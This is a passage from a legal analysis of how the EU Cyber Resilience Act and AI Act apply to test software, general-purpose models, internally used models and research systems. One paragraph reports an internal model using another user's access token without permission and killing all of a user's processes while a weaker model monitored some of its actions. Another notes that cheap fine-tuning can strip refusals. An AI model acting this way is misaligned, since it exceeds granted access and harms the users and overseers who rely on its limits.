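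If every download is a new product, a version that somebody downloads in 2033 needs support until 2038, however old it is. A developer who posted a program in November 2027 would also have to meet the full requirements for anyone who downloaded it a month later. If the version is the product, neither obligation applies, but a late customer may get much less than five years of fixes.

The European Commission chose something close to the first option in its March draft. It reasoned that when a manufacturer finishes a program and offers it online, it has in effect made a "virtually infinite number of copies" and supplied them all at once. The copies remain individual products, as the Blue Guide requires, but they share one date. In the draft's example, a company first offers version 1.0.0 on 1 January 2028. Copies that customers buy that day and on 15 January both date from 1 January. The company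 then issues a minor update, version 1.0.1. A copy of it bought on 30 January still dates from 1 January, because only a substantial modification creates a new date.

According to Orrick, the final guidance contains the same rule and adds that variants with different components, configurations or functions are distinct products. The draft limits the rule to standalone software that manufacturers supply digitally, so a program on a USB stick has the same date as the stick.

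The solution is practical and resembles the first-unit rule that the EU added to the AI Act's grace period in July 2026. It shares that rule's weakness, since a program that reaches the market just before 11 December 2027 can apparently stay on sale without meeting the security requirements until its manufacturer substantially modifies it. The Commission's reasoning does not automatically carry over to AI systems, because according to the draft, the guidance applies to no other EU law.

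### An AI assistant in "preview" for a year

Suppose a company releases an AI assistant as a laptop app in January 2028 and labels it "preview" until the end of the year. The app is free, but users must agree to let the company train its models on their conversations.

An app can be on the market even if it is free. Under recital 15, supply can be commercial if the manufacturer requires users to let it process their personal data for reasons other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Training a model on users' conversations is such a reason, at least where the conversations contain personal data. The company therefore needs either to comply with the Act or to rely on Article 4(3).

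Users of a test version must see a notice that the app does not comply with the Act and is available only for testing; the word "preview" is not enough. The notice must also be true. If the company advertises the assistant for everyday office work or charges businesses for it, it is supplying the app for purposes other than testing, even with the notice.

The Act sets no maximum test period, so a year is not automatically too long. The company would have to explain what it was testing and why that took until December. It might answer that it replaced the preview every month and that each version had its own short test. This is the argument about permanent development again, and it has some support in the wording of Article 4(3), which leaves open whether a new beta starts a new period. But under recital 37, the purpose of the clause is to let manufacturers release test software "before subjecting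 their products with digital elements to conformity assessment". A series of betas that never leads to an assessment does not fit that purpose, and an authority would have good reason to treat the software as an ordinary product without a CE marking.

If the company offers the same assistant only through a web browser, the Act mostly does not apply, and the company needs no exception. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the final guidance the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, including browser extensions. It does not cover software that runs remotely and that users only access, unless it supports a product's functions. The draft was less clear because it mentioned remote access alongside downloads when it explained how manufacturers supply software.

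The exception for supporting functions may bring an AI model that runs on a company's servers under the Act. The European Union's definition of a product includes "remote data processing" that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs for one of its functions. The laptop app cannot answer a question without the company's servers, so the software that runs the model there probably counts as part of the app. The same model on the same servers can therefore be covered by the Act when people use the app but not when they use the website. If the company built its app on another developer's model, that model would probably be outside the definition.

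Browser-only services from medium-sized and large providers are still subject to another EU security law, Directive 2022/2555, which covers cloud services, including software that customers use online. It regulates how the organisation manages its security risks and does not require products to undergo a conformity assessment, so it does not need a rule about betas.

### What the clause would do in the AI Act

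Article 4(3) suspends only the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. If the assistant were also a high-risk AI system, its provider would have to meet all the requirements of the AI Act from the first day of the preview.

If the legislature copied the clause into the AI Act, the clause would also apply to browser-based services, because the AI Act covers them. The recruitment company could then give employers a labelled test version that had not been through a conformity assessment. At present, the company would first have to follow the Article 60 procedure for real-world tests. The clause would work well for private previews for selected customers, but not for ordinary A/B tests, because the provider usually does not tell users that they are trying a new version.

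The clause would not exempt a service that changes 20 times a day from the rules. Under recital 37, users should be free to decline a test version, which is easy when they install software themselves. An online provider replaces the program for everyone, so it would have to run a stable version alongside the test version for customers who declined. That stable version would be on the market and subject to the full rules. The clause also would not matter for most AI systems that are not high-risk, since they have few requirements to suspend, or for tools that a company uses only internally, since it does not supply them to anyone.

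There is also a good reason not to copy this labelling approach for AI systems. A warning label works reasonably well for software security because the reader can choose not to install the program, or can install it on a spare machine. With a recruitment tool, the employer would read the label, but the people whom the tool may wrongly reject are job applicants, who would never see the label and could not opt out if they did. The Article 60 procedure is slower, but it requires the consent of the people involved in the test and lets the provider disregard or reverse the results.

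## General-purpose models: duties that begin before release

The maker of a recruitment tool or a laptop app has few duties under EU product law until it supplies the product to somebody. Duties for general-purpose models also formally begin when the model is placed on the market, but a company that plans to train a very large one may have to notify the European Commission before training starts. The July 2026 amendments did not change this, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists nothing in them that affects the duties on models.

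### One model from pre-training onwards

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They were published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

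Developers first train such a model on a very large body of data, then fine-tune it, and may later compress it or merge several versions. The Commission accepts that this makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it reads the word "model" broadly. In its view, a model's lifecycle starts with "the large pre-training run", the main run that gives the model its general abilities, and includes everything the same company later does to the model, before or after release. On this reading, the GPT-4o that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the sycophantic update of April 2025 were one model.

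Under the Commission's consultation draft, a company that changed its own model using more than a third of the original training compute would have created a new model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final version, reports that the final version applies this threshold only when someone other than the original developer changes the model.

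Under the final rule, companies don't have to produce a new set of documents after each round of heavy fine-tuning, but they also can't argue that version 5,000 is a separate model still in development. Suppose a company releases a model in September. By December it has trained a much stronger version from the same pre-training run, and only its own engineers use that version. On the Commission's reading, the stronger version is a later stage of a model already on the market, so the development exemption no longer covers it. To regain the exemption, the company would probably have to start a new pre-training run.

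### When an outsider changes the model

The European Commission considers a company that modifies somebody else's model to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary then need to cover only the modification. If the original was a systemic risk model, the modified one is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and manage the risks.

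It is not always clear who modified a model. A customer may fine-tune it through an online interface while the original company keeps control of the weights (the numbers that training produces). The Commission considers that control an important factor in deciding who made the change.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third compute threshold. The Technology's Legal Edge blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) objects that compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. It reports that institutions have fine-tuned openly available models with far less compute and quickly altered their capabilities in material ways. The objection is a good one, particularly for safety, because a modifier can remove a model's trained refusals with little compute. The Commission could still find a significant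 change below the threshold, because one third is only an indicator. But its *General FAQ* presents the threshold almost as a fixed rule, and modifiers will probably rely on that.

### The numbers for a large training run

Take a company that plans to train a language model with 3 × 10^25 operations. For models of the usual design, the European Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to exactly 3 × 10^25. The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware: the number of chips, multiplied by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. With chips that peak at 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed, the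 company needs about 7,800 of them for 90 days.

At a steady pace, this model passes 10^25 floating-point operations after 30 days, with two thirds of the training run left. The presumption of systemic risk applies from that point.

The duty to notify starts earlier. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies allocate chips long before a training run of this size, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start. If a company's estimate, finished on 1 March, shows that the model will meet the threshold, the company must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if it doesn't begin training until that day or release the model until 1 September. The deadlines for the framework and the report come from a voluntary code of practice and apply only if the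 company has signed it.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The estimate comes to 3.0 × 10^25, and the two-week clock starts |
| 15 March | Last day to notify; pre-training and the model's lifecycle begin |
| 12 April | Last day to adopt a safety framework, if the company notified on 15 March |
| 14 April | Compute passes 10^25, and the presumption of systemic risk applies |
| 13 June | Pre-training ends |
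| 1 September | Release; the safety report on the model is due |

The notification can be short, but it must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a company that expects to use 9 × 10^24 operations could use 1.17 × 10^25. That company need not notify at the start, but it must keep monitoring its compute use. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that the company keeps private, including data it discards. Safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research do not count.

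The company may argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk. Its duties still apply while the Commission decides, and the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason. Companies may use the procedure more often as training runs grow. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

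An outside modifier of this model would become a provider if it used more than 10^25 operations, which the same 7,800 chips could perform in 30 days. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a lower threshold of a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier that used 5 × 10^24 operations would become a provider if the original company had kept its compute secret, but not if it had published the figure. The original company could use 6 × 10^25 operations for further training without creating a new model.

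### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act tells providers of systemic risk models to assess and reduce risks but gives little detail on how. Independent experts supplied that detail in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission received on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security Chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only systemic risk models. In the chapter's first recital, signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout the lifecycle, "including during development that occurs before and after" release.

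Measure 1.2 puts this into practice at two levels. During development, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. A trigger could be reaching a certain amount of training compute or giving more people access to the model. Signatories must complete the full process of identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding safeguards at least once before release. They must do so again if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. In the example, the company could run only light tests in May but would have to complete the full process by 1 September.

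Measure 4.2 goes further by requiring signatories to find a model's risks acceptable before they continue to develop it, release it or use it. If a light test in May shows that the model has reached a level of capability for which the company has no safeguards ready, the company is supposed to fix this before continuing, so the commitment covers training itself. But the company both writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk, much as the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own product. The Code limits this discretion somewhat, since the criteria normally have to include measurable tiers of capability and the company must leave a safety margin.

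Signatories also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.1, they describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, they outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The AI Office can therefore learn that a model is writing training code for its successor or grading the successor's answers.

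The first report is due only when the company places the model on the market, and if the company sends a shorter interim version, the AI Office may receive the full report up to 15 business days later. If the company's engineers use the finished model from June to August to build the next one, the AI Office may not hear of it until September. After release, a signatory must update the report before it offers customers a deliberate change that materially alters the model's capabilities. For a change that only its own staff use, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

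### Who signed, and what signing does

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the Wikipedia article of that name. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported.

The Act's duties are the same for every provider, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing affects how a company proves that it complies. For signatories, the European Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of what they have done under it. Meta, which did not sign, has to show by other means that it meets the duties, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The same applies to xAI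 on the subjects of the chapters it did not sign.

Signing the Code carries less legal weight than complying with a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A code also cannot create duties that the Act does not contain. If the Act does not apply to a model before release, Measure 4.2 is a promise about that period, and there may be no legal duty for the Commission to enforce.

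### The conflict with the development exemption

In a question-and-answer paper, the Commission recognised that some duties on model providers relate, explicitly or implicitly, to the development stage. An article on the legal database Lexis+ contrasts this with Article 2(8) and lists the Act's relevance during development among the reasons companies find the law uncertain.

The provisions can be read together in two ways. On the first reading, the duties bind only a company that eventually releases its model, and they apply from release but also cover the development before it. On 1 September the company must be able to produce documentation of the training process, a summary of the training data and a proper risk assessment. Leaving this work until August would be unwise, but the company breaks no rule before release. On the second reading, the duties bind during development, and the company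 is already in breach if it has not notified by 15 March.

The Commission's statements mostly support the second reading. According to its FAQ, providers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk", and the risks they must assess include those that stem from development. Under the same FAQ, the systemic risk duties begin when the model meets the compute threshold, which is 14 April in the example. When the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission also expected companies that were training such models or planning to train them to notify it within two weeks.

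A company that disagrees has a good argument from the text of the Act. Guidelines, FAQs and the recitals that mention the "entire model's lifecycle" cannot narrow an exemption that the legislature wrote into an article. The Act defines a provider as somebody who places a model on the market, so before release there is no provider to bind. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission itself writes in the FAQ that the duties fall on companies "placing such a model on the Union market".

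This reply works less well against the duty to notify. Article 52(1) is also an article, and it expressly covers models that have yet to meet the threshold. If the duty began only at release, those words would have almost no use, because most of a model's training is normally finished by then. A court would be reluctant to read them that way, and could instead treat Article 52(1) as a specific rule that prevails over the general exemption, at least for models that a company intends to release.

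The case for applying the other duties before release is weaker because their wording contains nothing as clear. A court could reasonably read the lifecycle language as covering models already on the market and, looking back, how companies developed them. A company that plans to release a model has to do the work anyway, so the dispute mostly affects when it must do it. The dispute has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. But according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office relies mainly on technical dialogue with companies, so a court may not settle the question soon.

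### Trained, notified and never released

Suppose that the company notifies in March, finishes training in June and decides in August not to release the model. If the duties apply only when a model is released, and then retroactively, they never applied here. The company did not have to notify and owes no documentation.

If the duties apply during development, how long they last depends on whether they are tied to the company's plan to release the model or to the model itself. The European Commission describes companies that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market", which suggests that the company's intention matters. The duties would then have applied from April to August and ended when the company dropped its plan. That would be hard to supervise, because a company can abandon a plan and revive it without telling anyone. Alternatively, the duties might last as long as the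 model exists. The guidelines describe how a model can lose its systemic risk status when the Commission accepts that it poses no such risk, but they do not mention abandoned releases.

In either case the AI Office would know very little about the model. It would have a compute figure, a description of how the company arrived at it and, if the company had signed the Code, a general safety framework. It would not have a report on the model's capabilities, which is due only at release. A signatory would still have promised to protect the model from theft until it securely deletes the weights or publishes them, unless anyone can already download a more capable model.

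The company might also use the unreleased model to train a smaller one for sale (distillation). Suppose the smaller model takes 8 × 10^24 operations, including those used to generate its training data. Under the guidelines, the company need not add the 3 × 10^25 used for the larger model, so the smaller one stays below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk model. The guidelines do not settle whether the two count as one model. They list distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, but their rules on counting compute allow for the two to be separate. If the two are one model, selling the smaller version also places the larger one on the market, with all the duties that follow; otherwise, the larger model remains unreleased.

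The company may also keep the larger model for its own work. The guidelines treat certain internal processes as placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that the Act stops applying because a model stays in-house.

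## A model used only inside the company that built it

Staff at AI companies routinely use models that are unavailable outside the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, concludes that it is an open question whether the AI Act covers this use. Unlike California's law on frontier AI, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal use.

### How companies use unreleased models

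OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the company released it in March 2023. Companies have done the same with more recent models. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, "substantially internally before deploying it", according to the system card (a published safety report) quoted by Pistillo.

The system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports that Anthropic staff widely used several snapshots of the model in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, mostly for ordinary engineering work rather than evaluation. These snapshots worked on live company systems. In one case, the model needed to log in to the code-hosting site GitHub, found another user's access token on an internal system and used it without asking. In another, it treated one process as broken and shut down all of its user's processes on that system. Anthropic had an older model monitor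 about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions.

Sometimes a company does not make a model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, a precaution it had not taken with earlier models. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, largely because of its hacking abilities. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April, it conceded that the new model trailed Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic still named Mythos Preview, not the later Opus 4.8, as its most capable model.

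METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in May 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Its report, which Pistillo cites, covered February and March. The gap can be much longer for individual models; GPT-4's was six months.

Companies can use such models in any department, including legal and human resources. Pistillo is most concerned about models that help design and train their successors. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, runs on the company's Gemini models and has made training those models more efficient. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. If the Act covers internal models, companies that signed the code will have to evaluate them for this ability too.

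### Own use of an AI system

The case for covering internal AI systems is fairly simple, because a provider that supplies a system for its own use in the EU puts it into service. The Act's definition of an AI system does not mention who uses it, so it includes internal coding tools as well as public chatbots. Article 2 applies to providers wherever they are established. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making something available. On that reading, a company that gives its EU staff access to its own coding tool has put the tool into service.

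The use must also match the system's intended purpose, which is hard to establish for an internal tool with little documentation. Pistillo argues that if a company intends its staff to use a tool, that use is the tool's intended purpose. This seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid the Act by writing nothing down.

The development exemption does not change this result. In Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) covers the work a company does on a system before anyone inside or outside the company starts to use it, but not the work people later do with the system. The Act can therefore apply to a coding tool while the product it helps build is still in exempt development.

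If a company's staff mostly use a tool for their ordinary work, as Anthropic says its staff did, they are using it for its intended purpose, even if the company argues that they are testing it. Engineers who report a fault are testers as well as users, but what the company learns from them doesn't change that. Internal use doesn't always begin on a clear date, as it did with Mythos Preview. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave staff successive snapshots during late-stage training, for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and more staff took up the model over time. The exemption for scientific research would help only if the company had built the tool solely for science.

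For a coding assistant, however, being covered as an AI system changes little, because the assistant is not high-risk and is subject to few obligations, if any. The dispute matters mostly for the general-purpose model inside the tool.

### Staff in the EU and output from abroad

Two other parts of Article 2 of the EU AI Act can bring an internal system under the Act. One applies to deployers established or located in the EU. The definition of a deployer covers any kind of professional use, so a company can be the deployer of its own tool.

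Pistillo suggests that a foreign company's engineers in the EU might themselves be deployers if they use a coding agent that the company built overseas. The employer is more naturally the deployer, because the engineers use the tool under its authority, not their own. The Act would still apply, but the company or its local subsidiary would owe the duties.

The other part covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". In Pistillo's example, a foreign company builds a highly capable system, keeps it abroad and uses it there to speed up AI research. It then sends the results to its staff in the EU, who use them in their work.

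This provision needs some limit. Programmers around the world use AI to write code, and much of it ends up in programs that people in Europe run. If all of that code counted as output used in the EU, the Act would apply to the coding tools behind almost any imported software. Recital 22 offers a limit because it refers to output *intended* for use in the EU. Code that a company deliberately sends to its Dublin office would meet that condition.

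Both provisions mention only AI systems, so neither makes the duties on general-purpose models apply.

### A broad reading of placing on the market

Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting general-purpose models into service. An earlier version of Pistillo's analysis treated this omission as a possible objection to covering internal use, according to Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). The 2026 version offers two answers to that objection.

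One option is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The supply must take place "in the course of a commercial activity", and the Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in a trader's own business. If the same approach applies to the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available for its own business in the EU.

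For support, Pistillo cites the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. But his quotation leaves out a condition. According to the Commission's summary, the processes must either be essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU. The other eight examples, which the law firm Freshfields reproduces, all describe ways of giving outsiders access, such as a download, a cloud service or a mobile app. The Commission evidently thinks that some internal use places a model on the market, but the example does not support a rule that any business use is enough.

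The broad reading also removes most of the difference between the Act's two triggers. If a company's own business use already counted as placing on the market, the separate rule on own use would add only use outside a business. The legislature would have had little reason to distinguish the two triggers in four provisions, or to write "use on the Union market" in one definition and "use in the Union" in another. Pistillo acknowledges that the reading may fail for this reason, and he finds his second argument more persuasive.

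### The route through recital 97

Recital 97 deals with a provider that builds its own general-purpose model into its own AI system. If the provider makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", and the duties on models apply alongside those on systems. For an internal coding tool, the argument runs as follows:

1. The company connects its model to an interface, its code and the permissions needed to run commands. The result is an AI system.
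2. The company lets its staff in the EU use the tool, which puts the system into service.
3. Under recital 97, the company has now also placed the model on the market.
4. The duties on general-purpose models apply, including the systemic risk duties if the model is capable enough.

On this argument, very few internal models would stay outside the Act, because a model is of little use until a company connects it to other software. Pistillo also wonders, more tentatively, whether the legislature left "putting into service" out of the rule on models because it thought the recital already covered it.

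The rest of recital 97 partly supports the argument. It exempts, on certain conditions, models that a company uses for purely internal processes. That exemption would be unnecessary if internal use never triggered the duties on models. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

Pistillo adds that excluding general-purpose models would have an odd result, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but not to those built on the most powerful ones. This argument is weakened by the fact that a system running on a general-purpose model can still be covered as a system, even if the duties on the model do not apply. The legislature may have decided to regulate internal systems according to their use, and models only when their providers supply them to others.

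### The case against covering internal models

The argument depends on recital 97, and the Court of Justice does not allow recitals to override articles. Pistillo relies on this principle elsewhere in his chapter, citing judgments from 1998 to 2026, to reject a reading of recital 109 that would widen the exemption for scientific research. For recital 97, he cites *Casa Fleischhandel*, a 1989 judgment in which the Court held that a recital may cast light on how to interpret a rule but, in the same sentence, that it cannot itself be a rule.

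Whether recital 97 interprets the articles or adds to them depends on the case. If a company sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, customers get access to the model as part of the product, and the recital only confirms that this is a supply. If only the company's own engineers use the model, nobody outside the company receives anything. Treating this internal use as placing on the market comes close to inserting "or putting into service" where Article 2(1)(a) leaves those words out. The recital's reference to putting a system into service would still have a purpose if it didn't cover internal use, because the term also covers supplying a system directly to a customer for first use.

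Article 3(63) is an even greater obstacle. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release. The development exemption refers to activity "regarding" a system or model, which suggests work done on it. Article 3(63) instead refers to what the model is used *for*, and on an ordinary reading, a model that writes training code is used for development. It would then not be a general-purpose model under the Act, so recital 97 would not apply to it.

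Supporters of coverage can answer that the exclusion ends when the company places the model on the market, and that under recital 97 this happens as soon as EU staff start using the tool. This answer is circular because it depends on recital 97 applying, which the company disputes. The company's argument is also circular, because it depends on the model not yet being on the market. A court that starts from the articles will probably favour the company, because the exclusion is in an article and the rule that would end it is in a recital.

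How widely the company uses the model also matters, because recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A company whose engineers use a model only to build its successor can invoke the exclusion in Article 3(63) with some confidence. The case for coverage becomes much stronger if its lawyers draft contracts with the model and its recruiters summarise applications with it, because the company is then using the model to run a business.

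Even if the recital 97 argument succeeds, the exemption for internal processes may still protect the company. It has two conditions, and the company must meet both:

- the process is not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and
- it does not affect the rights of natural persons.

It is hard to say whether writing training code for a future product is "essential" for providing that product. The company could argue that without the model, its engineers would write the code themselves, only more slowly. An authority could reply that if the model writes most of the code, the product depends on it in practice. The word "providing" slightly favours the company, because it suggests delivering a product that already exists. It would fit a model that screens customers' requests or writes the daily updates to a live service better than one that helps to build next year's product.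 The training code may also affect people's rights, for example by selecting personal data for the next model to learn from.

The statement that systemic risk models should *always* be subject to the relevant obligations makes the exemption doubtful for the largest models. A company can argue that the "relevant" obligations are those the Act imposes on models within its scope, and that its model is outside that scope. This argument is consistent with Article 3(63), but it gives the word "always" little effect.

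### A coding model in San Francisco and Dublin

Suppose a US company with offices in San Francisco and Dublin trains a coding model with 3 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The model comes from a new pre-training run, so the Commission cannot treat it as a later stage of one already on the market. The company builds the model into an internal tool that writes the training code for its next product, which it plans to sell worldwide. Nobody outside the company has access to the model.

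The table shows how the result depends on who uses the tool and where, assuming the exemption for internal processes does not apply.

| Arrangement | The tool, as an AI system | The model, if recital 97 decides | The model, if the articles alone decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco staff run the tool and the code stays in the US | Outside the Act | Outside | Outside |
| San Francisco staff run the tool and send the code to Dublin, where colleagues use it | Covered through its output | Probably outside | Outside |
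| Dublin staff run the tool themselves | Covered as own use in the EU | Covered | Outside |

Under the first arrangement, the model is outside the Act on both readings, however capable it is. The company will have to comply when it sells the next product in the EU, but that does not bring the model used to build that product under the Act. The Commission lists use in internal processes that are essential to a product for third parties as one way a model first becomes available on the EU market. An authority might rely on that example, since some of those third parties will be in Europe, but this model is available only in San Francisco.

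Under the second arrangement, the rules cover the tool but probably not the model. Recital 97 applies when a provider makes a system available on the market or puts it into service, and own use counts as putting into service only if it takes place in the EU. Using the tool's output in Dublin is enough to bring the tool under the rules, but it does not put the tool into service there. Since few duties apply to a coding tool, the company could comply at little cost.

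The two readings differ only when Dublin staff run the tool. Under the reading based on recital 97, the company has all the duties of a provider of a systemic risk model, including publishing the summary of the training content, perhaps for a model it has not announced. Under the reading based on the articles alone, it has none of these duties until it releases the model.

The difference in timing can be large. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced its plans for the model on 7 April. If EU staff had been among the first users, the duties on models would have started on 24 February under the recital 97 reading, six weeks before the announcement. On GPT-4's schedule, the difference would have been six months.

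It is also unclear how use "in the Union" will be interpreted, as Pistillo notes. If the company's model runs on servers in Oregon and an engineer in Dublin types the instructions, the engineer is using it in Dublin in the ordinary sense. Taken literally, the phrase would also cover an engineer from San Francisco who uses the model during a week's visit to Dublin. A court would probably look for something more lasting before holding that the company had put a system into service in the EU.

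The company's legal structure could also matter. Staff in Dublin often work for a separate Irish company. Anthropic, for example, names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. If the US parent licenses the coding tool to an Irish subsidiary, it supplies the tool to another legal person. That might place the model on the market in the ordinary sense, without relying on recital 97. The company would answer that a transfer within a corporate group does not count as placing the model on the market. If the Dublin office is only a branch of the US company, there is no second legal person and this argument does not apply.

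The company can avoid most of these uncertainties by withdrawing the Dublin logins. Its staff in San Francisco can run the tool and send the code to their colleagues in Dublin, as in the second arrangement. The Act still covers the tool because its output is used in Dublin, but it probably does not cover the model that wrote the code.

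## Systems built only for scientific research

The company with engineers in San Francisco and Dublin could also try Article 2(6), which exempts its internal model from the AI Act if the model exists only for scientific research. The exemption applies even after staff in Dublin start using the model, so a company that could rely on it would never have to argue about when development stops.

Qualifying for the exclusion in Article 2(6) is difficult. The Act defines "put into service" but not "specifically developed", "sole purpose" or "scientific research and development", which also determine who qualifies.

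### What each phrase requires

The developer's purpose has to be scientific both when it builds the system and when the system goes into use. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) illustrates this with medical software. A university that builds a program to analyse cancer images and uses it only for laboratory research is exempt, but a hospital that builds a program to diagnose lung cancer and introduces it into routine care is not. A university that buys a company's diagnostic program purely for research is not exempt either, because the company developed it to diagnose patients.

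Meszaros and colleagues consider it unclear whether the exemption covers a melanoma detector that developers begin for a hospital but finish as a research tool. Read literally, "specifically developed" excludes the tool, even if it is identical to one built for research from the start. This matters little for most systems, because the high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose. A tool intended only for research on images is not a diagnostic device, so the Act would apply to it but impose few duties or none. The exemption matters more to developers of general-purpose models, whose duties depend on what the model can do.

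"Put into service" fits models badly because the Act defines the term only for systems. A court would more likely give the phrase its ordinary meaning, the start of use, than conclude that no model can qualify for the exemption, since that strict reading would leave the words "or AI models" in Article 2(6) with no effect.

"Sole purpose" means that a system with a second use loses the exemption. If the Dublin engineers study a model but also use it one day a week to answer customers' emails, it has two purposes. Intentions also change, as Meszaros and colleagues point out, and an authority may find it hard to prove what a developer originally intended.

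The words "including their output" in Article 2(6) matter because the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. Without these words, a research system in Boston could come under the Act when a laboratory in Leuven used its results. The words probably do not exempt a product that a company later builds from such results, because the product is a separate system with its own purpose.

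### General-purpose models in the laboratory

A company that trains a large language model and sells access to it did not develop the model specifically for science, even if a biologist uses it to plan experiments. Recital 25 supports this reading, since it keeps "any other AI system" that researchers use under the Act. The Dublin company's coding model falls outside the exemption for the same reason if the company trained it to write software for the whole business.

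The exclusion in Article 2(6) depends on why a model was developed, not on what it can do. A general-purpose language model might therefore still qualify if a university trained it solely to study how such models learn grammar.

Recital 109 looks more generous. It would free people who develop *or* use general-purpose models for scientific research from providers' duties, so using a model for science would be enough, whatever its developer intended. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) treats the recital as support for a separate research exception for these models. But, as Pistillo objects, a recital cannot widen an exemption set out in an article.

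Laboratories also build research systems on other companies' models, such as an assistant that designs chemistry experiments. Because Article 2(6) exempts systems *or* models, Pistillo thinks the assistant might be exempt even if the model inside it is not. The laboratory would then have no duties for the assistant, while the model's provider would keep its duties for the model. This is a sensible division, but another chapter of the same legal commentary has a different interpretation of the exemption.

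The result is less satisfactory when one company builds both the model and the system. Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market only through a system that the company has put into service. If Article 2(6) excludes that system from the Act, the company can argue that the recital does not apply to the model.

### A test from chemicals law

The scientific research exemption covers a system built for a single purpose only if that purpose is scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts this with "product-oriented" research, which qualifies only for the development exemption. The Act does not explain the distinction. Pistillo looks for it in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which also separates two kinds of research.

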